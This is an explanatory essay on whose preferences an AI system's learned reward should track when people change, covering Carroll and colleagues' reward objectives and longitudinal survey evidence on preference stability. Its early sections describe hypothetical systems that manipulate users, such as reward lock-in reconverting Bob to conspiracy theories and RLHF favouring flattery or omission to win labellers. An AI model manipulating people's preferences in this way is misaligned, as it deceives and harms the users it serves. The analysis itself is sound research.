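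$$ \max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}R_{\theta_0}(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\Big] $$

Here $\theta_0$ is the person's cognitive state at the start, and its reward function scores every later step, however much the person has changed by then. Changing Bob's mind does not affect how the system's behaviour is scored, so the system would seem to gain nothing by changing it. If Bob gave his rankings as his ordinary self, the objective works well, because the best policy leaves him alone.

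Now suppose Bob was already a conspiracy theorist when he gave his rankings. The frozen reward is +100 for showing him conspiracy theories and −100 for doing nothing. One day Bob loses interest for some unrelated reason. By his current preferences, showing him another conspiracy theory is worth −100 and doing nothing is worth +10. The frozen reward is still 200 points higher for showing him a conspiracy theory than for doing nothing, so the system shows him one, and he becomes a conspiracy theorist again.

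This is *reward lock-in*, in which a system keeps a person's preferences as they were recorded when its reward was learned, or changes them back. The system shows Bob what scores highest under the frozen reward, and this changes him back as a side effect, so the system doesn't need any representation of his preferences. In a milder version, Charlie uses a therapy chatbot. If he endorsed some unhealthy ways of thinking when the developer learned his reward function, the chatbot may keep encouraging them, even if he would otherwise have come to question them.

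Optimizing a frozen reward can also push people away from the preferences it records. Suppose, for example, that Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if poetry would not make him happy. He isn't pursuing this ambition, but his assistant could motivate him to, and he would hate being a poet if he became one. His initial reward function favours the life of a poet, so the best policy under it is to persuade him to become one and keep encouraging him to remain one. From then on, Derek rates every step at −10. With different numbers, his rating could be arbitrarily low and the policy would still be optimal under his initial reward function.

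Collecting new rankings would help Derek. They would record that he dislikes being a poet, and Carroll and colleagues find that a system that replans from his current preferences at each step stops encouraging him. Bob is harder to help, because if he is a believer when the developer asks again, he will give the same answer. Suppose there is a 5% chance on any given day that he has lost interest, and that the system wins him back by the next day. A developer who asks on a random day has a 95% chance of finding him a believer, and could easily take the repeated answer as evidence that his preferences are stable. To find out what Bob would want without the system, the developer would have to switch it off and give him time to change back.

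It is uncertain how far this applies to current language models. Carroll and colleagues liken ordinary RLHF to one of two other objectives, depending on what counts as a step. If each word or part of a word is a step, RLHF resembles what they call final reward, because the labeller judges the answer after reading all of it and the reward reflects their cognitive state at that point. This favours answers that win the labeller over by any available means, including flattery, an air of authority or omission. If each reply is a step, RLHF resembles myopic reward, because training usually maximises the score of the next reply alone. Initial reward is the closest match when a developer learns what a user wants at the outset and then trains the system over long simulated conversations against that fixed reward.

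These matches are loose. They assume, among other things, that the situation reveals the person's cognitive state and that different people change in the same way. If those assumptions fail, the learned reward is a mixture of many people in many states, and it may not describe anyone. Bob also used the system he gave rankings for, but most users of a chatbot never ranked anything for its reward model, so lock-in would hold them to somebody else's old preferences.

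### Eight objectives and what goes wrong with each

Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to decide whose preferences count:

| Objective | What it optimises | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Each step, under the preferences the person has at that step | Favours changing people so that they are easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | All steps, under the preferences the person ends up with | Ignores earlier objections, so it leaves even more room for influence |
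| Initial reward | All steps, under the preferences the person starts with | Can cause lock-in, or push people into lives they hate |
| Natural shifts reward | Each step, under the preferences the person would have had by then without the system | Gives up on helping people improve on that course, and still turns Derek into a poet |
| Constrained real-time reward | Real-time reward, using only policies that leave the course of the person's preferences unchanged | Often leaves the system with nothing to do |
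| Myopic reward | The next step only, under present preferences | Still favours clickbait, and makes the system less capable |
| Privileged reward | All steps, under one reward function that somebody chooses as the correct one | Somebody has to choose it, and it can still push people away from the chosen preferences |
| ParetoUD | Finds a policy that is at least as good as doing nothing under every reward function, and that no other such policy improves on for one without making it worse for another | Often allows only doing nothing |

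Final reward favors influence in even fewer steps than real-time reward does. With a single step, showing Bob a conspiracy theory scores 100, because the outcome is judged by the preferences he has once he believes it, while doing nothing scores 10.

Myopic reward prevents slow forms of influence but not quick ones. A system that optimizes only its immediate reward won't try to change someone gradually, but it will choose clickbait, which gets a click now and loses the user's trust later. A system with a longer horizon may avoid clickbait, which according to Carroll and colleagues was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. But a longer horizon can also favor other strategies, such as building an addictive habit.

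Regular retraining can also make a myopic system less myopic than it looks. Suppose a recommender picks the video with the highest predicted watch time for the whole session, and its developer keeps updating the predictions from the latest data. Each update reflects what the current system will recommend next. Carroll and colleagues show that if the predictions are accurate enough, this process converges on the policy that long-term reinforcement learning would find.

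ParetoUD is their own proposal. The letters UD stand for unambiguous desirability. A policy $\pi$ is unambiguously desirable if

$$ EU_\theta(\pi)\;\ge\;EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}})\quad\text{for every }\theta\in\Theta $$

where $EU_\theta$ is the expected total reward under $R_\theta$ and $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ is the policy that does nothing. The comparison always stays within one reward function, so we never have to weigh the believer's points against ordinary Bob's. It also allows some influence. Taylor is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher, and the assistant can persuade Taylor of either. The future cook would rather have become a cook and the future teacher a teacher, but both agree with present-day Taylor that staying stuck is the worst outcome. The assistant may therefore encourage either career.

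The drawback is that the system often can't do anything. Each conspiracy theory lowers ordinary Bob's reward from +10 to −100, so a single one is enough to make a policy worse for him than inaction. In four of the five examples for which Carroll and colleagues list optimal policies, ParetoUD picks the default. They suggest that if nothing passes the test, developers should ask whether to build the system. That advice is reasonable for Bob's system, but the test would also rule out much of what people want from a teacher or a therapist.

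Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone on the couch. Her AI trainer can nudge her to work out or leave her alone. While tired, she rates a nudge −100 and being left alone +10. After a workout she feels energetic and rates a nudge +100 and being left alone −100. Her ratings are the same as Bob's, and each action changes her state just as it changes his. Yet many people would want the trainer to nudge her, and few would want the system to convert Bob. If those intuitions are right, any rule that uses only the numbers will get at least one of the cases wrong, because it must treat them alike.

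We could object that the model leaves something out, such as the fact that conspiracy theories are false. Carroll and colleagues accept that their argument partly depends on an incomplete description, but they doubt that developers can elicit everything relevant from people and put it into the rewards, especially for a system that has to deal with every kind of influence at once. The examples are small and use invented numbers, so they show only that each objective can fail, not how often real systems go wrong.

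### Putting the person's state of mind into the situation

Stigler and Becker's approach of keeping tastes constant and describing circumstances more fully seems to avoid the question of whose preferences count. We could include $\theta$ in the situation and use a single fixed reward function $R(s,\theta,a)$, just as the formula for Ana included whether she was short of time.

That formula gives the value of a recipe to Ana when she is busy and when she has time, but not whether moving her from one state to the other is an improvement. This matters if the assistant can affect how much time she has. The longest recipe scores 2 when Ana is busy and 14 when she has time, so an assistant that persuaded her to cut her working hours would gain 12 points on the same recipe. Ana might be grateful, or she might like her job and be appalled that the assistant had tried to influence her hours.

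Carroll and colleagues see two ways to read such a formula. The first scores each step with the $\theta$ the person has at that moment. This is real-time reward, with all its problems, and choosing it already answers the question of whose preferences count. The second leaves open which $\theta$ should score which step, so the fuller description doesn't settle that question.

They also prove that once someone has chosen an objective, we can always rewrite the problem with one fixed reward function by including the whole history in the situation. We still have to choose the objective, since a single reward function can represent any of them.

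### Past, present and future selves

Philosophers have long asked which of a person's preferences should guide their own decisions when those preferences change. *Reasons and Persons* (Parfit, 1984) describes somebody who had always wanted to be a poet and then changed their mind. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, gives the similar case of Blandine, who wanted for years to be a musician but has completely lost that desire and is now committed to particle physics. On the same day, friends ask her to join their band and a university offers her a place to study physics. A reward model trained when she wanted to be a musician would recommend the band, but it is hard to see why she should join.

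Under the present-aim theory, one of the views Parfit discusses, Blandine should go to university. The theory holds that people should act on the aims they have now, with no special weight for those they will have later. Carroll and colleagues compare it to initial reward, but add that the comparison may only work if the system keeps replanning. This matters for rankings collected once, because a frozen reward model keeps following the aims a person had on the day of collection. A year later, those are past aims, and the present-aim theory gives Blandine no reason to care about them unless she still shares them. If anything, the theory supports frequent retraining.

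A theory that counts only present preferences has more trouble with the future. Pettigrew imagines Erik, who can pay an extra £50 into his pension this month and receive a trip to a theme park when he is ninety. He would love the rides now but probably won't at ninety. On this theory, he should apparently pay. A defender can reply that Erik's present aims include enjoying himself when he is old, so he already has a reason to keep the money. That works if Erik cares about his older self, but some people don't care about theirs. Parfit also considers a self-interest theory, on which people should do what will be best for them in the long run, even against their present desires. On that theory, Erik should keep his £50. But it needs an account of what is best for somebody whose standards change, and Carroll and colleagues find the theory not specific enough to turn into an objective.

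Pettigrew would let every self count. He treats a person as a group whose members are their past, present and future selves, and averages what those selves value:

$$ U(o)\;=\;\sum_i w_i\,u_i(o) $$

Here $u_i(o)$ is the value that self $i$ places on outcome $o$, and the weights $w_i$ sum to 1. The person picks the option with the highest expected value of $U$, using their current probabilities.

We can apply this to Bob by giving ordinary Bob a weight of $w$ and the believer $1-w$. Each step of inaction is then worth $10w-100(1-w)$, and each step of influence is worth $-100w+100(1-w)$. Inaction is worth more if $w$ is above 0.645, so ordinary Bob needs almost two thirds of the weight to keep the conspiracy theories away. This is partly because the believer's numbers are further apart. If we rescale both sets of values to run from 0 to 1, a method Pettigrew considers for comparing selves,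 ordinary Bob needs only half. The verdict depends on the weights and the scale, and Bob's choices don't determine either.

The main objection is that the theory constrains the weights too little. Burri's (2022) *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves* illustrates this with Pettigrew's example of Fernando, who can sign a binding agreement to give 10% of his pension to effective charities. He wants to sign now, but he knows that when he retires he will prefer to spend the money on portraits of himself and his pets. The formula supports signing under some weights and refusing under others, and rationality requires only that the weights add up to 1.

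Pettigrew replies that some weights are more reasonable than others, even if rationality doesn't dictate them. He gives more weight to selves who are psychologically closer to the present one, because they share more of its memories and values. Fernando should therefore sign. Past selves also have a claim if the person now justly benefits from their sacrifices. Suppose Blandine can afford university only because she spent ten years saving for a recording studio. On this view, she may have to give her old ambition some weight after all, even though she no longer shares it.

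Burri is not satisfied, and gives the example of Fernanda, who wants the portraits now but knows that she will prefer charity when she retires. Judged by closeness, Fernanda should spend the money on portraits, yet it seems at least reasonable to give more weight to her more generous future self. Pettigrew could add moral merit to his list of considerations, since he never claimed that the list was complete. But Burri argues that a theory this accommodating gives little practical guidance. She still recommends the book, because she doubts that any work in decision theory could do much better.

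A developer who pools old and new rankings also sets such weights, often unintentionally, and they may reflect only the labelling budget. Under Pettigrew's approach, the developer would at least have to choose the weights openly and justify them.

Carroll and colleagues point out that when an AI system acts repeatedly, even reasonable weights can produce inconsistent plans if the person sets them afresh at every decision. Weighting by closeness could also miss slow influence. If a system changed Bob a little each week, next week's Bob would always be close to this week's and so get a high weight. After a year, Bob might have changed a lot without any single step looking objectionable.

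In *Transformative Experience* (2014), L. A. Paul raises a more basic doubt about whether people can know the values that such a calculation needs. Some experiences, such as becoming a parent, change what a person values, and nobody can know what they are like without having them. Pettigrew writes in his preface that he struggled for over a decade with whether to adopt a child, partly because he might come to value time with the child above time with friends, which he does not do now. If he cannot know what being a parent would be worth to him, he cannot give it the value that the calculation requires.

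His answer is to treat his future values as one more thing he is uncertain about and assign probabilities to what they might be. Other parents can provide some of the evidence. Carroll and colleagues sketch much the same procedure for machines, in which a developer learns each reward function from people already in the relevant cognitive state and uses records of many people to learn how they move between states. Paul replies that such a choice would not be authentic, because the person would be relying on facts about others to decide who to become. This objection seems weaker against predicting someone's preferences than against acting on the prediction. An assistant could use other parents' rankings to guess what Ana would like after the birth of a child, but that would not justify steering her towards having one.

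Carroll and colleagues report that Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein later proposed a test for this kind of steering. They argued in 2019 that a nudge is legitimate if the person is better off afterwards by their own judgment. Pettigrew objected that successful manipulation would pass this test, since Bob is delighted with his conversion once it has happened. He proposed requiring the person's agreement both before and after the nudge. Unambiguous desirability extends his test from a single nudge to a whole policy. Taylor's assistant passes the extended test. Bob's system fails it, as does Diana's trainer, because Diana says no when she is on the couch.

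## Surveys that follow the same people for months or years

How often these conflicts arise depends on how much people's preferences change, and the most direct way to find out is to ask the same people twice. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this for preferences about AI in *PRISM-X*. In November 2023, 1,500 people from 75 countries wrote a few sentences on how a language model should behave, then rated answers from 21 models. In September 2025, 530 of them took part again.

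The 530 participants had much more experience of AI by 2025. The share who used language models daily had risen from 5.3% in 2023 to 32.3%, and the share who had never used one had fallen from 19.4% to 2.1%. When Kirk and colleagues showed the participants their old statements, 488 of them (92.0%) still agreed or strongly agreed that the statement represented their preferences. This suggests that using AI does not quickly change what people want from it.

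The participants could then edit the old text to match what they wanted now, and 46.8% did. Only 42 people had not endorsed their statement, so at least 206 of the 248 editors had just endorsed the text they changed. The edits were short, averaging 121 characters, but an edit's length is a poor measure of how much it changes the meaning. For example, turning "long answers" into "short answers" takes four single-character edits. Some participants only fixed their spelling, while others softened a rule, dropped it or replaced it.

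Kirk and colleagues used a language model to extract the topics from both versions of the text and grouped them into 20 clusters. Only the wish for guidance tailored to the user became significantly more common, rising from 42.2% of participants to 49.8%. Honesty, politeness, impartiality and citing sources did not become significantly more common. The comparison is biased towards stability because more than half the participants left their old text as it was, and so count as unchanged on every topic.

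We also don't know what the other 970 people would have said. The returning group resembled the original one in gender, education and region, and was only slightly older. But people who had lost interest in AI, or come to dislike it, might well skip a 52-minute study of chatbots, and comparing demographics would not reveal that. The share of the original 1,500 who would endorse their statement could be anywhere from 33%, if none of the absentees did, to 97%, if all of them did, though neither extreme is likely.

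### Why agreeing with an old statement is a weak test

Suppose Ana wrote in 2023 that an assistant should be helpful, honest and clear. She used to prefer a two-page answer about roast chicken, and now she prefers six lines. She can still agree with her whole statement, because she didn't specify in it which answer counts as clear. Most general principles are also compatible with opposite rankings of the same answers.

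Showing participants their old statements also favours agreement, because anyone who disagrees has to work out what is wrong and rewrite the statement before moving on. Participants may also be reluctant to contradict themselves. Because the statement draws attention to what it contains, they may not notice that it leaves out something they have since come to care about.

Asking people to write a new statement without seeing the old one would be a harder test, but it would overstate change instead. Most of us would choose different words, and probably different topics, if we answered the same open question twice in a week. A researcher would need a second group to rewrite their statements after a few days, and could count only differences larger than that group's as lasting change.

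PRISM-X participants wrote new prompts and compared new models instead of ranking the 2023 answers again, so the study does not measure how many of the old rankings would be different now.

The study by Kirk and colleagues indirectly tests whether old ratings still predict what people prefer. They used DPO to train two versions of a small Llama model on the 2023 ratings. One learned from everybody's ratings pooled together, and the other also learned a separate representation of each participant. Without knowing which model was which, participants compared these two with the untuned Llama and with a version that received a description of the participant in its prompt. They preferred the first answer of the individually tuned model in 31.8% of trials and that of the pooled model in 28.5%, compared with 22.0% for the untuned model and 17.7% for the prompted one. Ratings nearly two years old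 were therefore still a useful guide to participants' preferences. The advantage held even in conversations about emotional wellbeing, which the 2023 study had not included.

Much of that advantage came from length. The tuned models' first answers averaged 355 characters, against 306 for the untuned model, and every extra 100 characters multiplied the odds of being chosen by 1.57. Once Kirk and colleagues accounted for length, the pooled model lost much of its lead, while the individually tuned model kept a significant one. People's preference for longer answers could easily outlast their subtler preferences. The study included no model trained on 2025 ratings, so we can't tell how much better one would have done.

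The individually tuned model beat the pooled one by only 1.46 points on a 100-point scale. This may be because people mostly want the same things from a chatbot, or because their individual tastes had partly changed since 2023, which would hurt the individually tuned model more than the pooled one. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

### Whether attitudes settle or keep moving

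Language models are too new for long surveys of what people want from them, but sociologists have followed other attitudes for much longer. In *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, Kiley and Vaisey (2020) analysed 183 items from the General Social Survey, which interviewed each panel of American adults three times over four years, between 2006 and 2014. The items covered politics, free speech, race, gender roles and habits such as going to church.

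They compared two models of how a person answers the same question repeatedly. In the *active updating* model, people adjust their previous answer, so changes last. In the *settled dispositions* model, each person has a fixed baseline, and events move them away from it only temporarily. If someone scores 4 in the first interview and 2 in the second, the active updating model predicts another 2 in the third, while the settled dispositions model predicts a 3, the average of the first two answers.

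Kiley and Vaisey estimated which prediction fitted better with

$$ \mathbb{E}(y_3)\;=\;\alpha+\beta\,\big[\varphi\,y_2+(1-\varphi)\,y_1\big] $$

where $y_1$, $y_2$ and $y_3$ are a person's three answers, $\beta$ measures how well the earlier answers predict the last one, and $\varphi$ is the weight on the more recent of the two. A $\varphi$ of 0.5 means that both earlier answers are equally informative, as settled dispositions imply. Active updating pushes it towards 1.

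The results were mixed but pointed more towards settled dispositions than lasting change. Most of the apparent change between interviews was either temporary or measurement error. Lasting change was somewhat more common among younger people. It was also somewhat more common in public behaviour, such as church attendance or party membership, than in private attitudes.

A developer can use $\varphi$ to decide how much weight to give old rankings. If people return to a baseline, a developer who collects a second round should average it with the first, because a reversal in the second round is probably temporary. Averaging loses this advantage when preferences have changed permanently.

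But a $\varphi$ near 0.5 does not prove that nothing is drifting, because noise in the answers also pulls $\varphi$ toward 0.5. Suppose every real change is permanent, and between interviews people's true positions move with a variance one tenth of the variance between people at the start. Without noise, $\varphi$ would be 1. If the noise in each answer has half that starting variance, the expected $\varphi$ is 0.57. An analyst with a modest sample could easily mistake this for settled dispositions, though the true positions follow the updating model exactly.

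The method also does not detect a change that everybody shares. If the whole population moves one point up the scale, the intercept $\alpha$ absorbs the shift and $\varphi$ stays the same. Kiley and Vaisey acknowledge both limitations. The second is serious for a reward model fitted to pooled rankings, because such a model is most likely to become wrong when everyone shifts in the same direction.

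The four years covered by *Measuring Stability and Change* may also be too short, since few weddings, births or retirements could be observed per person. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) argues that the finding of stability conflicts with growing evidence from longer panels that attitudes change after such transitions, and it uses six long-running panels to reconcile the two. *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture* accepts that lasting change in adulthood is usually slow, and proposes a measure of how much of the systematic variation in a panel comes from change within people. Slow change can still add up. If 2% of people permanently changed their view each year and none changed back, 98% would hold their original view after one year but only 82% after ten.

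### Stability depends on how researchers measure a preference

Economists and psychologists have measured willingness to take risks in many ways, so it is a good test of how much stability depends on the question asked. Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, combined 358 measures from 33 panels with 579,114 respondents. Measurements were months to about 20 years apart.

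The analysis used retest correlations, which show whether people keep their places relative to one another. If everybody became more cautious by the same amount, the correlation would not fall. The model uses the time between measurements to separate random error from real change. Random error lowers the correlation even when the gap is very short, and real change lowers it further as the gap grows. For example, if a measure correlated at 0.60 after a day and 0.45 after five years, random error would account for the drop from 1 to 0.60, and real change for the drop from 0.60 to 0.45.

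The reliability figures below give the share of the differences between people that is not random error.

| Kind of measure | Example | Average reliability | Range across areas of life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated attitude | How willing are you to take risks? | 0.61 | 0.52 (work) to 0.66 (recreation) |
| Reported frequency | How many times did you drink in the past week? | 0.60 | 0.18 (ethics) to 0.91 (smoking) |
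| Behavioural task | Choosing between lotteries | 0.25 | 0.21 (insurance) to 0.33 (investment) |

Retest correlations fell substantially as the gap between tests grew. The decline was clearer for the first two kinds of measure than for behavioural tasks, where error already accounted for three quarters of the differences. Stated attitudes to risk were most stable in middle age, which fits Kiley and Vaisey's finding about younger people and suggests that rankings from a young workforce may go out of date sooner. About half the original PRISM participants were under 35.

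Ranking two chatbot answers is more like doing a behavioural task than stating an attitude, because the person makes one specific choice in a specific situation. We should therefore expect single rankings to be less repeatable than general statements like those in PRISM-X. But reward models learn from many rankings, and Bagaïni and colleagues found that measures combining many items were considerably more reliable than single-item measures.

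Averaging won't help if the two kinds of measure capture different things. The correlation between stated attitudes to risk and behavioural tasks was about 0.1 or lower, and unreliable measures explained little of the disagreement. PRISM-X shows a similar gap. Participants turned first, or wrote most, to the model they said they preferred in only about 30% to 39% of cases, compared with 25% expected by chance. A person's stated principles could therefore stay the same for years while their choices changed, or the other way round.

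### People's forecasts of their own change

*The End of History Illusion* (Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson, 2013) gives reason to doubt people's predictions of how long their preferences will last, so a developer may not be able to use those predictions in place of a second survey. In studies with more than 19,000 adults aged 18 to 68, the researchers asked some people how much they had changed over the past ten years and others how much they would change over the next ten. They compared the forecasts of people of one age with the memories of people ten years older, so that both covered the same decade of life. At every age, people predicted less change than people ten years older remembered.

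In the survey of preferences, 7,130 people named their favourite music, food, holiday and hobby, and their best friend. Half reported whether each had been the same ten years earlier, and the rest predicted whether each would be the same ten years later. Again, the second group predicted less change than the first group reported. The difference was smaller among older people but persisted in those over 50.

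The psychology writer Christian Jarrett objects in *"The end of history illusion" illusion* (2013) that none of these participants answered twice, ten years apart, and that older people may simply misremember how they used to be. Quoidbach and colleagues had a partial answer for personality, based on 3,808 Americans who had completed a personality questionnaire twice, about ten years apart. The agreement between their two sets of scores was 0.52. Among the earlier participants, agreement was 0.51 between current and remembered scores and 0.65 between current and predicted scores. People therefore remembered about the right amount of change and predicted too little. But the comparison used a different sample and a different questionnaire, and it did not cover favourite foods or bands. For those, Quoidbach and colleagues argued that people are unlikely to forget, for example, who their best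 friend was.

The mathematician Jordan Ellenberg, as Berreby reports, raised a different problem, which is that someone can expect to change without knowing how. Suppose each of the five favourites has an independent 30% chance of changing over ten years. The best guess for each one is that it will stay the same, so a sensible person predicts no changes. But on average 1.5 will change, and the chance that at least one does is 83%. Counting predicted changes would make this person look biased even though they made no mistake.

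Another study, of 1,163 people, avoids Ellenberg's problem by asking only how much they had changed, or would change, as a person overall. It found the same difference, but this version relies entirely on memory and does not ask about any particular preference. The evidence for the illusion is therefore reasonable for personality but weaker for preferences. It still gives developers little reason to trust a labeller's promise that a ranking will last, and some reason to prefer PRISM-X's question about the past, which was based on a written record.

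### When the average moves but nobody changes

In 1972, more than 40% of American adults supported laws against interracial marriage. Kiley and Vaisey note that three decades later the view had become so rare that the General Social Survey dropped the question. Average opinion can shift like this even if every individual keeps the same opinion for life, because older people die and younger people with different views reach adulthood. Kiley and Vaisey think their results broadly support this account of how public opinion changes.

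The same thing can happen in a labelling workforce within a month. Suppose home cooks choose the longer of two recipes 70% of the time and students choose it 30% of the time. In the first round, three quarters of the labellers are home cooks and the rest are students, so the longer recipe wins 60% of the comparisons. The developer hires through a different agency for the second round, and three quarters of the labellers are students, so the longer recipe wins only 40%. If a reward model were fitted to each round, the gap between the longer and shorter recipes' rewards would go from +0.41 to −0.41, even though no one's preferences had changed.

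If the developer knows which group each labeller belongs to, it can split the change in the overall rate into two parts:

$$ \Delta P\;=\;\sum_g w_g\,\Delta p_g\;+\;\sum_g p'_g\,\Delta w_g $$

Here $w_g$ is group $g$'s share of the labellers in the first round, $p'_g$ is the group's rate of choosing the longer recipe in the second, and $\Delta$ marks the change between rounds. The first sum is the change within groups, which is zero in this example. The second is the change due to who was asked, which accounts for the whole fall of 20 points. This split can be wrong if the people within a group also change, for example if the agency recruits a different type of student. Following named individuals avoids that problem. The participants can also change on public voting sites such as Chatbot Arena, where visitors compare two models' answers.

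How the developer should respond to a change in the mix of labellers depends on whom the reward model is meant to represent. If half the assistant's users are home cooks and half are students, the right rate was 50% in both rounds, and the developer should reweight the labellers to match the users. But if students are replacing home cooks among the users, the group's preferences have changed even though no individual's have, and the developer should update the reward model to match.

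A survey that follows the same people can't by itself detect changes that come from new users, because newcomers never enter the sample. PRISM-X followed 530 people who had joined in 2023, so it can't show what someone who first tried a chatbot in 2025 would want. Researchers who want to represent the current population need a fresh sample alongside the returning one.

*Temporal stability of risk preference measures* describes a laboratory experiment that measured people's attitudes to risk twice. Results were remarkably stable for the group but not for individuals. If equal numbers of people move in opposite directions, a reward model for the whole group can stay accurate while a personalised one becomes inaccurate for many users. Individual results can also vary because of noise, which largely cancels out in the group average.

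### Causes, and rankings of the same answers

A panel can show which way preferences moved and roughly how fast, but it is much weaker evidence of why they moved. Participants' wish for personalised guidance grew during the same 22 months in which they began using AI far more often. They may have come to value it through experience. But companies also added and advertised memory and custom instructions in those years, which could have had the same effect even on people who hardly used AI. Comparing heavy users with light users wouldn't settle the question, because people who want a personalised assistant have more reason to become heavy users.

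Two surveys also can't show whether the 7.6-point rise was gradual or happened in one month. A third would help show whether it lasted.

For reward learning, the most useful follow-up would be to show people the same answers again. The original PRISM study recorded more than 68,000 ratings and linked them to the people who gave them, so researchers could show returning participants some of their old prompts and answers, without the old scores, and ask for a new ranking. Reversals would be hard to interpret. Even within one sitting, PRISM-X participants ranked their highest-rated model first only 68.8% of the time, so a good part of any disagreement after two years could come from inconsistency that was already present in a single session.

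## Repeated choices: telling a changed preference from a noisy answer

Researchers can measure how inconsistent people's answers are by asking the same question twice in one session and again some days later. Few people's preferences change within half an hour, so when two answers from one session disagree, the cause is mostly noise. If answers given days apart disagree more often than answers from the same session, noise alone can't explain the difference unless it has grown.

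### How much disagreement noise can produce

Suppose Ana prefers one of two recipes, and noise flips her answer with probability $e$ each time she compares them. Two of her answers disagree when noise flips exactly one of them, which happens with probability $2e(1-e)$, or 18% of the time when $e$ is 10%.

Now let a share $r$ of people's leanings reverse between two sessions. Write $D_w$ for the rate of disagreement within a session and $D_b$ for the rate between sessions. If a leaning stays the same, two answers from different sessions disagree with probability $D_w$. If it reverses, they disagree unless noise flips exactly one of them, so the probability is $1-D_w$. Therefore

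$$ D_b=(1-r)\,D_w+r\,(1-D_w)\qquad\text{and}\qquad r=\frac{D_b-D_w}{1-2D_w} $$

If answers disagree 10% of the time within a session and 18% of the time between sessions, $r$ is 0.08/0.80, so about 10% of the leanings reversed. Without the within-session rate, the 18% could also mean that 18% of the leanings reversed and the answers had no noise, or that no leanings reversed and each answer had a 10% chance of going against the person's leaning.

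Even with both rates, we can't be sure that anything reversed. Let $p$ be the chance that somebody chooses A in the first session and $q$ the chance in the second. Subtracting the average disagreement within the two sessions from the disagreement between them gives

$$ \big[p(1-q)+q(1-p)\big]-\big[p(1-p)+q(1-q)\big]=(p-q)^2 $$

The extra disagreement is thus the average squared change in the chance of choosing A. An extra 8 points could come from 10% of leanings reversing, or from 32% of comparisons going from a certain choice to a toss-up. Measuring disagreement within each session would distinguish the two, because it stays at 10% if leanings reverse but rises from 2% in the first session to 18% in the second if choices become toss-ups.

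The calculation also assumes that people don't rely on their earlier answers when a question is repeated. If Ana remembers her first answer and repeats it, disagreement within the session might fall from 18% to 10%, and the formula would give 10% reversals when there were none. The formula can also underestimate reversals if close comparisons are both noisier and easier to reverse. For example, half the comparisons might have no noise and no reversals, while the other half have 20% disagreement within a session and 20% reversals. The true share of reversals is 10%, but the formula gives 7.5%.

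A temporary mood can also look like a changed preference. If Ana is exhausted on Tuesday, she may choose the short recipe both times she is asked that day, then go back to the long one on Thursday. A third session helps to distinguish a bad day from a lasting change.

### Repeated choices between kidney patients

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2026) repeated questions within and between sessions. Participants chose which of two hypothetical patients should get a single available kidney. Eight facts described each patient, including years on the waiting list, number of child dependents and years of life the transplant would add. Each session had 60 comparisons and took about 22 minutes, and the sessions were about two days apart on average. Six comparisons appeared twice in every session. The researchers shuffled the order of the patients and the facts to make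 the repeats harder to recognise.

Of the 1,410 people who took part, 1,227 passed the attention checks. The analysis covers the 404 who gave valid answers in at least three sessions, including 132 who completed all five. People who stay for at least three sessions may be more careful than those who drop out, so the study may understate how inconsistent a typical participant is.

The six repeated comparisons varied in difficulty. In one of the easiest, Patient A would gain five more years of life than Patient B, but B was better on the other seven facts. In one of the hardest, each patient was better on four of the eight facts. Patient A's advantages included a longer wait and no criminal record, while Patient B's included more dependents and a longer life after the transplant.

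On average, 6% to 20% of a participant's answers to a repeated comparison differed from their most common answer. This rate, called response instability, was higher for comparisons with more trade-offs.

Under the Bradley-Terry model, fixed preferences could produce that whole range, from 6% at a reward gap of 2.75 to 20% at a gap of 1.39.

The measure also pools answers from all the sessions, so it can't distinguish noise from a changed preference. Suppose Ana and Ben answer the same comparison twice in each of five sessions, and both choose A eight times and B twice, which gives each of them a response instability of 20%. Ana chooses B once in the second session and once in the fourth, so she contradicts herself within both sessions. Ben chooses A throughout the first four sessions and B both times in the fifth, so he never contradicts himself within a session and may well have changed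 his mind.

Neither the paper nor its appendix reports the within-session and between-session rates separately, so we can't estimate the share of reversals from the published figures. The raw data should allow it, since the 404 participants produced roughly 10,000 pairs of answers within a session.

Keswani and colleagues argue that the instability isn't just random noise, because it was higher when a participant found the comparison difficult, used more of the facts or took longer to answer. But answers to close choices are noisier under Bradley-Terry too, so we would see the link with difficulty even if every participant's preferences were fixed.

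### Whether people's decision rules changed

Keswani and colleagues also looked for change in the other 48 or so comparisons in each session. They fitted a separate logistic model to each participant's choices in each session, then measured how far the predictions of each pair of models agreed beyond chance on 10,000 random comparisons. Agreement fell as the time between sessions grew (Spearman correlation −0.12, p < 0.001).

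This correlation between longer gaps and lower agreement is the study's best evidence of drift, because constant noise would lower agreement equally whether two sessions were two days or eight days apart. The correlation is small, though, and drift isn't the only possible cause. Agreement would also fall with time if participants were still working out how to do the task in the first session and never changed afterwards, because the first of the five sessions is in only one of the four pairs of neighbouring sessions but is part of the pair furthest apart.

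Two earlier, smaller studies help estimate how much disagreement between such models comes from fitting them to so few choices. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) used the same kind of kidney comparisons in up to ten sessions over two weeks. They recruited 30 people for one study and 82 for the other, and analysed the 19 and 52 who gave at least 300 responses. They also simulated a participant that always followed a fixed list of rules, and fitted models to its choices in the same way.

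| Pairs of models compared | Agreement, first study | Agreement, second study |
|---|---|---|
| Same artificial participant, different sessions | 88.3% | 88.6% |
| Same real participant, different sessions | 80.9% | 79.6% |
| Different real participants | 75.2% | 73.4% |

Even a perfectly consistent participant appears to change by 11 or 12 points between sessions. Real participants fell a further 7 to 9 points below that baseline, which Boerstler and colleagues take as evidence that people changed how they decided. But the artificial participant had no noise. A fairer baseline would have fixed preferences and be as noisy as the real participants, and it might account for some or all of the remaining gap. Models of the same person agreed only about six points more often than models of different people, so a developer would need a lot of data per person before a personalised reward model was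 very useful.

People changed their answers to repeated comparisons mainly when the choice was close. Response instability was about 1% for comparisons on which nearly everybody agreed, and between 10% and 14% for the four that divided participants. Only 5 of the 52 people in the second study gave the same answer every time to all six repeated comparisons. Answers that departed from a person's usual choice took longer, so people don't seem to have rushed them. In one comparison, these answers took 13.7 seconds on average, against 9.1 for the others.

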